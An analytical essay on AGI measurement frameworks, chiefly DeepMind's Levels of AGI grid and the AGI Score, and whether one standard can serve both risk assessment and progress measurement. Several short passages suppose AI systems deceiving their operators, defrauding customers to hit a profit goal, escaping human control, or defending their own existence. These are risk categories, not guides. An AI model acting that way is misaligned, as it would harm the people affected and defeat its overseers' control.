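# Should a shared standard for AGI measure risk or progress?

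## AGI scales and the two jobs they are asked to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI at least as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks, such as reading a contract, planning a journey or learning the rules of a new game. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded what is now Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Definitions have multiplied since, and people still dispute the exact one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, has separate entries for a system that can do most economically valuable work, one that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, one that matches people across the domains psychologists test, and one that can do original science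 from hypothesis to experiment.

These differences lead to disagreements about actual systems. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, its president, Greg Brockman, announced that the AGI era had begun. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed, citing Astra as evidence. Legg thought this was premature. He doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 on an interview in the *Financial Times*.

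A shared standard might settle such an argument, or at least make clear what it is about. Such a standard is a set of categories, measures and cut-offs that many parties agree to use when they describe AI systems. Carmakers have a similar standard in the numbered levels of driving automation.

A capability is something a system can do, such as translating Turkish or finding a security hole in a program, whether or not anyone uses it for that purpose. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers measure a capability and compare systems. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) compare Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on two benchmarks. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, the model scored 13.20, while human contestants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. That put the model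 1.99 standard deviations above their average, in about the top 3%. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it solved 41% while people averaged 64.2%, which put it in roughly the bottom 16%. This unevenness is called "jaggedness", and it is a problem for any scale that gives each system a single number.

Progress measurement means finding out how far AI capabilities have advanced, over time or towards a goal. The next Gemini model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 75% of the same visual puzzles, and comparing that with the earlier 41% is a small example of progress measurement.

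Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how severe the harms from a system are, to decide what to do about them. A developer might work out who would want to use a model to break into a hospital's network, test how much the model helps with the break-in, and collect reports of incidents once the model is on sale. These three steps (threat modelling, capability evaluation and incident reporting) are among the practices that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. A test score can be only one input to such an assessment, because the developer also has to know something about the attackers and the hospital.

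The harms in question vary widely. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for instance if an AI system outwits the people in charge of it and takes control for good. Ongoing harms are those AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, harm to users' mental health, or fraud by a caller who has cloned a relative's voice. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that AI safety incidents now affect millions of users.

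### The grid

The best-known attempt at a common scale is *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), by eight researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg. They first circulated it in 2023, presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. They start from nine earlier definitions of AGI or something close to it, beginning with Alan Turing's imitation game, and draw from them six principles that they think any usable definition should meet.

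1. Judge capabilities and ignore processes. A system need not think as people do, or be conscious, to count as AGI. This rules out the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", which requires the machine to have a mind and for which no agreed test exists.
2. Judge generality and performance together. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots were already AGI because they could attempt almost anything. Morris and colleagues answer that breadth counts for too little when the system is not reliably correct.
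3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, and leave physical ones optional. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. A robot that can cook in a stranger's kitchen is more general than a program that cannot, but AGI does not have to cook.
4. Judge potential and leave deployment aside. A system that can do the work qualifies even if nobody has put it to work.
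5. Choose tasks that people value in real life, even where a quiz would be easier to score. The technical name for this is ecological validity.
6. Describe the path to AGI, with stages along the way, and avoid a single finishing line.

The grid follows from the second and sixth principles. One axis is generality, which separates narrow systems, built for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. The other axis is performance, which has five levels, plus a level zero for things that are not AI.

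| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | none | calculator, compiler | people doing piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini (2023 versions) |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | not yet achieved |
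| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional ("Virtuoso" in earlier versions) | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish | artificial superintelligence (ASI), not yet achieved |

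The comparison group changes between Level 1 (Emerging) and Level 2 (Competent). An Emerging system has to match an unskilled person. From Competent upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. For any skill that most people lack, reaching the 50th percentile is therefore much harder than doing better than the average person.

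A general system does thousands of tasks at different levels, so the grid needs a rule for combining those levels into one rating. Morris and colleagues use the minimum performance over most tasks. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and may be far better on some. Let *c* be the cut-off for a level and *q* the share of tasks that counts as "most". A system reaches the level if it performs at *c* or above on at least a share *q* of the tasks, and its rating is the highest level it reaches.

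Suppose we apply the rule to ten tasks, with *q* set at 90%. System A performs at the 99th percentile on eight of them and at the 30th on the other two. Only 80% of its results reach the 50th percentile, so it is rated Emerging rather than Competent. System B performs at the 55th percentile on all ten and is rated a Competent AGI. B's higher rating is right as a measure of how close AI has come to human breadth. But someone worried about misuse would want to know which eight tasks A is so good at. If one of them is breaking into computers, the more dangerous system has the lower rating.

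AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, is about the easiest case to classify. It does one clearly scoped task, so it belongs in the narrow column, and the rule about "most tasks" doesn't affect its rating. The people with the relevant skill are scientists who work on protein structure. AlphaFold predicts structures better than the best of them, which puts it above 100% of humans and makes it a Level 5 "Superhuman Narrow AI".

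The rule is needed for ChatGPT as it stood in September 2023, because its level varied by task. It would attempt almost any task one could type, so it goes in the general column. Morris and colleagues judged it Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at mathematics, factual accuracy and most other tasks. Since most tasks were at the Emerging level, they rated the whole system Level 1, or "Emerging AGI". They wanted developers to publish the full mix of levels in a model's documentation because they recognised how much the single label leaves out.

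Some placements follow the rules less neatly. DALL-E 2 is rated Expert because it produces better images than most people can draw. Most people can't draw well, though, and Expert requires reaching the 90th percentile of those who can. Either the comparison group shifted from skilled people to people in general, or the rating is generous. Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate and say that unambiguous ones will have to wait for a standard set of tests.

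### Where the authors would put later systems

The "Emerging AGI" label for the chatbots of 2023 is now dated, and it would be useful to have the same team's rating of their successors. Todd's early 2026 essay, *Do we already have AGI?*, takes the 2025 revision as evidence that AI had still reached only the Emerging level. I think that reads too much into the text.

The revised paper still dates its assessment of chatbots to September 2023, and the general systems in its grid are all from that year. The revision renamed a level but does not appear to include new ratings for the models of 2025.

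*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, provides better evidence. Its authors include Legg and Allan Dafoe, who both also co-wrote the grid. The paper uses "AGI" to mean the Competent level and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, which would put them at Emerging on the grid. Legg's comments on Astra in September 2026 are consistent with that placement, though he was answering a claim about OpenAI's definition and gave no level.

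Legg has also started using a different scale in public, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, up to new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence goes beyond that. He gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says he stood by that forecast in September 2026. Minimal AGI sounds like the grid's Competent AGI, but Legg's two scales don't quite line up, because minimal AGI is measured against what people typically do and Competent AGI against the median of skilled adults.

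### Risk and autonomy

Morris and colleagues intend the grid to measure risk as well as progress. They argue that debate about AGI tends to jump to the most extreme outcomes, and that a series of levels would help policymakers notice the risks that come earlier. They then sketch which risks belong to which levels.

"Levels of AGI" attributes most of the likely harm from narrow systems at every level, and from general systems below Expert, to people misusing them, whether by accident or out of malice. Emerging and Competent systems may also do the task wrongly. Expert AGI probably reduces that risk, but it can replace human workers in one industry after another. Most concerns about existential risk arise at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, where a system that outperforms its operators across a broad range of tasks might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. Rapid progress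 through the levels is a further danger. If one country reaches superintelligence first, its military advantage could destabilise international relations before diplomacy has caught up.

So risk does not simply rise with the level, because some dangers shrink as systems improve. Morris and colleagues also give no probabilities or estimates of severity, and they call a fuller analysis of each level a critical step still to come. They point out that the order in which a system acquires skills may matter for safety, and that strong chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning could be a dangerous combination. Two systems with the same rating could differ in this respect.

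"Levels of AGI" adds a separate scale for autonomy because capability is only a precondition for harm. The interface, the task, the setting and the user also affect whether harm occurs. A model poses different risks when it drafts emails for a person to check than when it sends them unsupervised, even though its capabilities are the same. The autonomy scale describes how people and the system divide the work.

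| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Likely once AI reaches | Example risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | the human does everything | sketching with a pencil | no AI needed | those of the status quo |
| 1: Tool | the human controls the task and automates dull parts of it | grammar checker | Competent Narrow AI | loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | the AI has a substantial role, but only when a human calls on it | summarising a set of documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
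| 3: Collaborator | human and AI work as equals | training against a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | one-sided emotional attachment, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | the AI leads and the human guides it or does sub-tasks | AI-led scientific discovery | Expert AGI | mass loss of jobs, society-wide ennui, decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5: Agent | the AI acts with full autonomy | autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or ASI | misalignment (the AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend), concentration of power |

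Higher capability "unlocks" more autonomy, but nobody has to grant it. Someone may build an AGI and give it little autonomy, or give it more in one setting than in another. Morris and colleagues want people to keep even Level 0 available, for example in schools and examinations.

The table reserves full autonomy for Exceptional AGI or beyond and lists autonomous assistants as not yet unlocked. Yet the Singapore AI Safety Institute counts the growing deployment of autonomous agents among the main developments of the past year, while the table's creators place AI below Competent. The mismatch may be partly because today's agents fall short of Level 5, which presupposes a system that acts as people intend without constant oversight and consults them when it should. But people can also hand over control before a system is ready for it, and then the risks in the bottom rows appear before AI reaches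 the capability level listed beside them.

Meredith Ringel Morris, the grid's lead author, allows for something similar in a 2026 paper on jaggedness written with Dafoe and others. They now describe a level of AGI as a floor of general capability with spikes rising above it. They think the floor still matters because a complex attack needs planning and reasoning as well as one outstanding skill, and a system with an Emerging floor is less likely to have large effects whatever its spikes. But anyone who tracks only the floor could miss a dangerous spike. They leave open whether a Competent floor with the wrong spikes might bring risks that people would have expected, based on the original grid, only at higher levels. This is a conjecture, and they ask for empirical work on it.

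### Testing

Morris and colleagues call it controversial whether an AGI benchmark should test for dangerous abilities, such as deception, persuasion or advanced biochemistry, but they lean towards including them. Most such abilities also have good uses, so a test of general capability would be incomplete without them. Under the fourth principle, the rating concerns potential, so testers can work in a sealed environment and need not release anything. They also suggest including items matched to the safety levels at which the developer Anthropic requires stronger safeguards. They see a danger in publishing such tests, because a malicious developer could use a public test of biochemical skill to train a model to do better at it. They offer no solution and leave the problem to further research.

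The two jobs can conflict over how much of a test to publish. Researchers who measure progress generally want to publish enough for others to repeat the test, while those who assess a weapons risk may have good reason to keep the questions secret. Secrecy also helps when measuring progress, since a model that has seen the questions in training will score too high.

The choice to rate potential also suits measuring progress better than measuring risk. Morris and colleagues sensibly argue that if AGI had to replace workers before it counted as AGI, laws, social resistance and safety concerns could hold back the rating without changing what the system can do. That would make progress harder to measure. But rating potential gives a model locked in a laboratory the same score as an identical model with a hundred million users, although only the second is in a position to harm the public at large.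 DALL-E 2 shows a smaller gap between potential and use. Morris and colleagues rate it Expert in theory but think it may be only Competent in practice, because most users cannot write the prompts that bring out its best work. They conclude that benchmarks should approximate performance in deployment, which fits their fifth principle but is in slight tension with the fourth.

The grid has no benchmark yet. Morris and colleagues deliberately propose none, because they think the job is immensely complex and needs people from many organisations and disciplines. They leave open which tasks belong in the test, whether some are compulsory, and what share a system must pass, so the *q* in the formula above has no set value. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%. They want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, including open-ended and interactive ones that may need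 human judges. Until somebody builds it, two careful people can apply the grid to the same model and give it ratings one level apart.

Google DeepMind has begun to fill the gap with a proposal by Burnell and colleagues, including Morris, Dafoe and Legg. They call Levels of AGI a first step and write that the field still lacks a clear framework for measuring progress. They propose testing systems on ten cognitive faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and reporting what percentage of a human sample the system outperforms on each. This produces a profile of ten scores, whereas the grid gives a single level. The human sample also differs, since it represents adults with at least an upper secondary education, while the grid uses skilled adults. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that several faculties lack good tests and that cognitive tests are no substitute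 for trying a system out in the setting where it will be used. They leave what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do, for separate study.

In their ICML abstract, Morris and colleagues offer the levels for three jobs, as "a common language to compare models, assess risks, and measure progress". Critics object that the best language for one of these jobs may not be the best for another. The grid gives this objection some support, because its rating hides unusually strong individual abilities, one of its principles sets deployment aside, and Morris and colleagues had to supplement its list of risks with a second scale. These problems don't prove that a better-designed standard would fail in the same way, so whether one language can do all three jobs well remains open.

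## The argument that risk and progress need different languages

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) make this argument in a single paragraph of *Unsocial Intelligence*, a survey of the political and ethical choices in definitions of AGI. They doubt that one language would be best for all three jobs that Levels of AGI is meant to do. They say that finding the best language for risk requires a judgement about which risks are more important. Someone who thinks existential risk is the biggest danger might choose a different standard from someone who is more worried about the harms AI already causes.

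The critics pose the key step in that paragraph as a question and don't set out premises, so the argument below is a reconstruction. They might not accept all of it. "Language" here means a standard's categories, measures and cut-offs.

1. Assessing risk and measuring progress are different goals.
2. Which language is best for a goal depends on the goal.
3. Which language is best for assessing risk depends on which harms matter most.
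4. People disagree about which harms matter most, and they do so partly because they hold different values.
5. Conclusion: no single standard is both best for each goal and neutral between those values.

### The premises

The first premise is hard to deny. If a hospital fixes a network flaw that an AI model could have exploited, the risk from the model falls but its capabilities don't change. One objection is that the two goals are too closely linked for the difference to matter. Burnell and colleagues offer their framework for measuring progress partly to help policymakers, who struggle to govern AI well without solid measurements, and risk assessors need to know what a model can do. But measuring risk and measuring progress can draw on the same facts and still be different jobs, so the premise holds.

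The history of intelligence testing supports the second premise. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built the first IQ test in 1905 to help institutions identify pupils with learning difficulties, and doctors now use cognitive tests to help detect the onset of dementia. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Making Intelligence*, argue from such cases that the use of a test partly determines which abilities it should cover, and they find the same in AI benchmarks. The designers of SuperGLUE wanted a simple measure of progress towards general language understanding, so they averaged eight tasks into one score. The designers of HELM wanted to find out whether language models benefit society, so they took tasks from real uses, including detecting toxic language, and reported many metrics, which makes it harder to rank the models. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) contrasts definitions in a similar way,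 and finds that those from academic research are powerful for building theories but don't address governance.

Temperature is a good counterexample to the claim that different goals always need different languages, because cooks, nurses and weather forecasters all use it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) takes up the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's idea that a good scientific concept is fruitful, meaning that it helps people state many general laws, and gives temperature as an example. Carnap also described psychologists who defined a quantity by an exact set of tests, looked for laws connecting it with other quantities, and dropped it when they found none. If general capability is like temperature, and a system's level predicts most of the dangers people care about, one scale could be best for measuring both risk and progress. Only evidence can settle whether that is so.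 The argument can safely assume that the best language *can* differ between goals, but not that it always does.

The many attempts to describe AI risk give the third premise some support. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a proposal for people who audit AI systems, counts dozens of risk taxonomies, which rest on different principles and serve different groups. But perhaps a good risk language could cover every harm and leave readers to weigh the harms against each other. Doctors record blood pressure and eyesight on the same chart without deciding whether a stroke is worse than blindness. Zeng and colleagues did something like this in AIR 2024, which collects 314 types of risk from eight government regulations and sixteen corporate policies.

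This is a good defence of catalogues but a weaker defence of a standard with measures and cut-offs. The benchmark that accompanies AIR 2024 turns the list into tests, but *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* points out that these examine only the model, while an audit for regulators would also have to cover the wider system and its setting. Even if a list of harms can be written without judging which matter most, that judgment is needed to choose which risks to test thoroughly on a limited budget and to decide how bad a result must be before a company delays a release.

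The fourth premise, that values account for part of the disagreement over AI risk, is the most open to dispute, because much of that disagreement is about facts. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) traces part of it to different views of what intelligence is. Realists, who think of intelligence as a single general capacity, tend to worry about a superintelligent agent pursuing one goal across every domain, while pluralists, who think of it as many separate abilities, tend to worry about the combined effects of specialised systems in different settings. Realists and pluralists could share all their values and still want different risk standards, and better evidence might bring them together. The paper also allows that many researchers take both kinds of risk seriously. But even two people who agreed on every probability would have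 to rely on their values to weigh a small chance of a disaster against a certain but much smaller harm.

### What follows from them

The first two premises support only the weak conclusion that one language may not be best for both risk and progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go no further, since they say it is unclear whether one language would be best for each goal. The stronger conclusion, that one language is not best for both, requires a case in which the two goals call for different ratings. The two imaginary systems in the previous section provide one, since the system that might be outstanding at breaking into computers had the lower rating.

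The strong conclusion that one language can't adequately serve both risk and progress needs a further premise, that any language good enough for one falls short for the other.

| Language | Usefulness for measuring progress | Usefulness for assessing risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 9 |
| C | 7 | 7 |

Language A is best for progress and Language B is best for risk, so the weak conclusion holds. The strong conclusion fails if a score of 6 is good enough, because Language C then serves both purposes adequately, although it is best at neither. If the minimum is 8, no language on the list is adequate for both, so the strong conclusion holds.

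Let *p*(*L*) be how well a language *L* serves progress and *r*(*L*) how well it serves risk, and let *P* and *R* be the lowest acceptable scores. The weak conclusion is that the language with the highest *p* may not have the highest *r*. The strong conclusion is that no language has both *p*(*L*) ≥ *P* and *r*(*L*) ≥ *R*. The four premises don't determine *P* or *R*, and how high to set *R* depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do.

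The claim about neutrality comes from the third and fourth premises. If the best risk language depends on which harms matter most, and people with different values disagree about that, then whoever picks a best risk language takes a side. A standard for risk alone would therefore be no more neutral than a combined one, so neutrality is not a reason to want separate standards. Separate standards might still be useful because each could do its job better.

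### Thick concepts

The objection rests on a broader claim about intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that it is a "thick" concept, which is the philosophical term for a concept that describes and evaluates at once. In their example, calling someone open-minded describes how she responds to new evidence and also praises her for it. Health is thick too, because calling someone healthy includes a judgement that her condition is good. The 2024 paper extends the point to AGI, since anyone who defines AGI has to say which tasks count and what counts as doing them well.

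The LessWrong post *stuart russell and melanie mitchell on munk debates* describes an exchange between two AI researchers. Melanie Mitchell said that a machine that burns up all the energy in the universe to carry out some simple task would lack common sense, so it would be a mistake to call it superhumanly intelligent. Stuart Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as readily as beneficial ones. The post suggests that they were using "intelligent" for different concepts. On the thick-concept view, Mitchell's use includes a standard of good sense that Russell's leaves out. This difference matters for risk because a scale based on her use could give this catastrophic machine a low rating.

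Researchers have tried to remove value judgments from the concept of intelligence by making it a technical term. Some psychologists study Spearman's *g*, a hidden statistical factor that accounts for the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. They derive *g* from the correlations between test scores, apparently without having to decide what intelligence ought to be. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only the most general of three levels at which scores vary. It doesn't settle how to sort abilities into families such as working memory, or which specific tasks are worth testing, and benchmark designers have to make both choices.

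In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter seek an objective mathematical definition of intelligence that applies to any machine. In a 2007 paper, they characterise intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that such definitions count only the pursuit of given goals and leave out the ability to judge which goals are worth having. They consider this omission a choice about values because it favours machines that cannot question what their designers ask of them.

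*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) gives a more modest reply. It accepts that every definition of AGI embeds values, but holds that its own five conditions on a system's architecture are matters of fact. For instance, whether a system can revise a single body of knowledge without retraining doesn't depend on whether anyone approves. That seems right, and it also applies to benchmark scores, such as Gemini 3 Pro's 75% on a set of visual puzzles. Values come in when somebody decides to define AGI by these conditions or puzzles.

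The reconstructed argument doesn't need intelligence to be a thick concept, because its premises are about harm, which is evaluative on any account. The thickness of intelligence is instead a problem for measuring progress. If progress means progress towards abilities that somebody has judged worth having, then measuring it also involves taking a side, though perhaps on a less heated question.

### A mere convention?

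A defender of Levels of AGI can accept all this and say that a standard is only a convention. People agree on A4 because a shared paper size makes it easier to buy printers, not because A4 is the true size of paper. They could likewise agree to call a system "Competent" when it passes certain tests, without making any claim about what intelligence really is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call such an account "deflationary" and think Levels of AGI at least starts out as one. Morris and colleagues ask for a clear, workable definition and are willing to change it. They judge systems by capabilities for now, but allow that researchers may one day understand models' inner workings well enough to include processes in the definition.

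If the levels are only a convention, as the deflationary reading holds, then it is no objection that they miss the essence of intelligence. But a convention can suit one purpose and not another, so this reading doesn't settle whether the levels should measure risk or progress.

Conventions also change what people do. The critics cite the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, who argued in 1998 that common measures help large institutions to coordinate and to automate decisions, while weaker groups often resist by insisting that some things can't be measured. Once people have organised their work around a measure, they come to take it for granted, as they have with grades of grain and university rankings. Debbie Hopkins and Tim Schwanen made the same criticism in 2021 of the levels of driving automation, the model for Levels of AGI. They argued that these levels, which the engineers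 behind them presented as an aid to clear communication, also promote a single, expert-led vision of the future of transport and help to remove obstacles to automated cars. Such effects don't make a convention bad, since people may want them, but they do make "only a convention" a weak defence against the charge of taking sides.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses how well various AGI definitions would help settle claims about actual systems, adds the practical worry that Levels of AGI has no agreed procedure for revising its levels or choosing its benchmarks. Both remain tied to Google DeepMind, which wrote the framework and can still revise it at its own discretion, whereas a convention usually belongs to the people who use it.

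### Suleyman's million dollars

The critics argue that Levels of AGI is more than a convention, partly because of what Morris and colleagues say in it about a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Suleyman would give an AI system $100,000 and ask it to turn the money into $1,000,000 over several months. Morris and colleagues find this narrower than OpenAI's definition of AGI, which covers most economically valuable work. They add that the test might introduce alignment risks, because it rewards only profit. A system intent on making the million might, for example, defraud its customers. The critics infer from the remark about alignment risks that Morris and colleagues want a definition that keeps those risks low, although the paper doesn't state that aim at the start.

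The critics overstate their case a little when they write that Morris and colleagues reject Suleyman's definition because of alignment risks. Morris and colleagues name the risk as the second of two drawbacks, praise his emphasis on complex, multi-step tasks that people value, and list his definition among those that fit their Competent AGI level. Their worry about profit may also be only about running the test safely, just as a crash test that endangered bystanders would be a bad test even if it measured the right thing. If so, the worry has no bearing on what the levels mean.

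The inference is still partly right. Somebody had to think alignment risks worth mentioning, and the people who might lose money to Suleyman's machine aren't mentioned. The critics have better evidence in the fifth principle of Levels of AGI, which requires tasks that people value and counts social and artistic value alongside economic value. That principle is openly a judgement about what matters. Morris and colleagues are also open about their general interest in risk. Their abstract gives assessing risk as one of the purposes of the levels, but they don't specify there which risks they mean.

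The three critics have since softened this part of their case. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), they and thirteen co-authors grant that people could set a society-wide standard and state openly which risks it addresses. This would make the standard's values explicit, and they cite Levels of AGI as an example of work that could take this approach. Stating the risks openly would largely resolve the complaint about unstated aims without requiring a second standard.

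Being open about the value choices behind a definition of AGI may not be enough, however. In their 2024 paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on Elabbar's study of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summary for policymakers gets 89% of its government reviews from developed countries. Elabbar argues that disclosing the value choices behind a technical report does little for lay readers who can't work out what the alternatives would have been. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues expect the same of AGI definitions, and they want the people AI affects to have a say in writing them.

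### Adding autonomy

Morris and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the objection in print, and their September 2025 revision does not cite the critics. But their original text supports a good reply. They never say that a capability rating is enough to assess risk. They pair the grid with the scale of autonomy and expect the combination to support better risk assessments than capability alone.

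Suppose a company has a system at the Emerging AGI level. If people use it as a consultant, asking it to summarise documents, the autonomy scale's example risks include over-trust and targeted manipulation. If the company turns the same system into a companion with its own personality, it becomes a collaborator, and the scale adds one-sided emotional attachment to those risks. The risk assessment changes even though the progress rating stays the same. A defender of a shared standard can say that this is one language with two parts, and that people can use whichever parts they need to measure risk or progress.

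This is quite a persuasive answer to the strong conclusion, since a standard can reasonably have several parts. *The AI risk repository* (2024) set out to build a common frame of reference for risk alone and still ended up with two intersecting taxonomies, having found that neither could absorb the other. One classifies risks by whether a human or an AI causes them, whether they are intentional, and whether they arise before or after release. The other sorts them into seven domains of harm. If risk by itself needs two scales, a standard for risk and progress can have two as well, and the scale they share may save much work.

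Giving this reply also means accepting the weak conclusion. Morris and colleagues measure progress with the grid alone, but they add a second scale, for autonomy, to assess risk because the grid alone is not the best language for that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats autonomy in their framework as a separate dimension that plays no part in classifying a system, so anyone can rate progress without it. The result could be called one language with two parts or two languages with a shared vocabulary, and the difference is mostly one of naming. It matters more whether a risk assessor can learn much from the shared part, the level of general capability, that she couldn't learn more directly by testing for the specific ability that worries her.

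Adding autonomy also doesn't affect the third and fourth premises. The autonomy scale lists emotional attachment at one level and concentration of power at another, but doesn't indicate which is worse. A regulator with the money to investigate only one of them would need some other basis for choosing.

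## What a progress measure records and what a risk measure records

So far, the support for the premise that the best language depends on the goal has come from IQ tests and a pair of benchmarks. A harder test is to compare what people record when they measure progress with what they record when they assess risk. These records differ in at least four ways, but not every difference supports using two languages.

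Sometimes an assessor can work out the risk figure from results that somebody has already collected to measure progress. All she needs then is another summary of the same data, such as the highest score instead of the average. At other times she needs facts that no progress test collects, and the standard needs new categories or measures. That is a change of language worth arguing about. (A new cut-off is strictly a change of language too, but it costs next to nothing.)

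### Breadth and peaks

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a progress measure called the AGI Score. It defines AGI as AI with at least the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten domains of ability drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100 so that breadth counts.

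| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Seeing and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

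These scores date from October 2025. No later scoring seems to have appeared, so 57% is not a reading of AI today.

Mathematics accounts for 6 of the 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Hearing and speech account for another 6, because GPT-4 could not process sound. Counting the two gains equally is reasonable for measuring how much of the range of human abilities AI now covers, but not for measuring danger. Somebody worried about weapons design would care more about the mathematics, while somebody worried about phone fraud might look first at the 2 points GPT-5 earned for its synthetic voice.

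Hendrycks and colleagues call the equal weights in their total score one reasonable choice among several. They warn that a system could score 90% overall while storing no long-term memories, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They advise publishing the whole profile of scores.

With a profile, one set of results can answer quite different questions. Take a fresh pair of imaginary systems. System A scores 60 out of 100 in all ten domains, and System B scores 95 in three domains and 45 in the other seven. Their averages are the same:

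- System A: (10 × 60) / 10 = 60
- System B: (3 × 95 + 7 × 45) / 10 = 60

Under a progress rule that requires at least 50 in most domains, A passes and B fails, because B reaches 50 in only three. A risk rule that flags any system with 90 or more in a listed dangerous domain does not flag A. It flags B if one of B's three peaks is in a listed domain, but not if all three are in domains like music and French grammar. Progress and risk therefore need separate summaries, but both can be drawn from the same twenty scores.

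Giving the dangerous domain more weight in the average would be a poor substitute for the risk rule. Suppose that domain carries half the weight, and System C scores 95 there and 10 everywhere else. C's weighted average is 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 10 = 52.5, still below A's 60.

Whether C is dangerous depends on who supplies the missing skills. A human chemist can make up for a system's poor planning, but a system that acts alone has to rely on its own skills, including its weakest. Anyone worried about AI escaping human control therefore has a reason to track the breadth of a system's abilities as well as its peaks. This makes breadth relevant to measuring both risk and progress.

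The AGI Score would not support the risk rule very well. None of its ten domains is virology or hacking, and each domain has a maximum of 10 points. GPT-5 already scores 10 in mathematics, so a later model could solve research problems in mathematics without gaining a point.

Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, shows how much a progress measure can leave out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report it published with the model, gives a score of 91% on research-level mathematics problems. In another test, the model wrote working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) in 245 of 250 attempts against an outdated version of the Firefox browser's code that lacked some of its usual defences. But Mythos 5.1 outputs only text, so on the AGI Score it would get none of the 3 points for a synthetic voice and probably few of the 3 for producing pictures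 and video. GPT-5 earned 4 of those 6 points.

This is no fault in a measure of distance from a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the dangers separately, and define six other kinds of AI that they consider strategically relevant:

- **Pandemic AI** can engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic.
- **Cyberwarfare AI** can plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure, such as an energy grid.
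- **Self-Sustaining AI** can keep itself running indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- **Recursive AI** can do all the work of AI research and produce markedly better systems without human input.
- **Superintelligence** greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain.
- **Replacement AI** does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, physical ones included.

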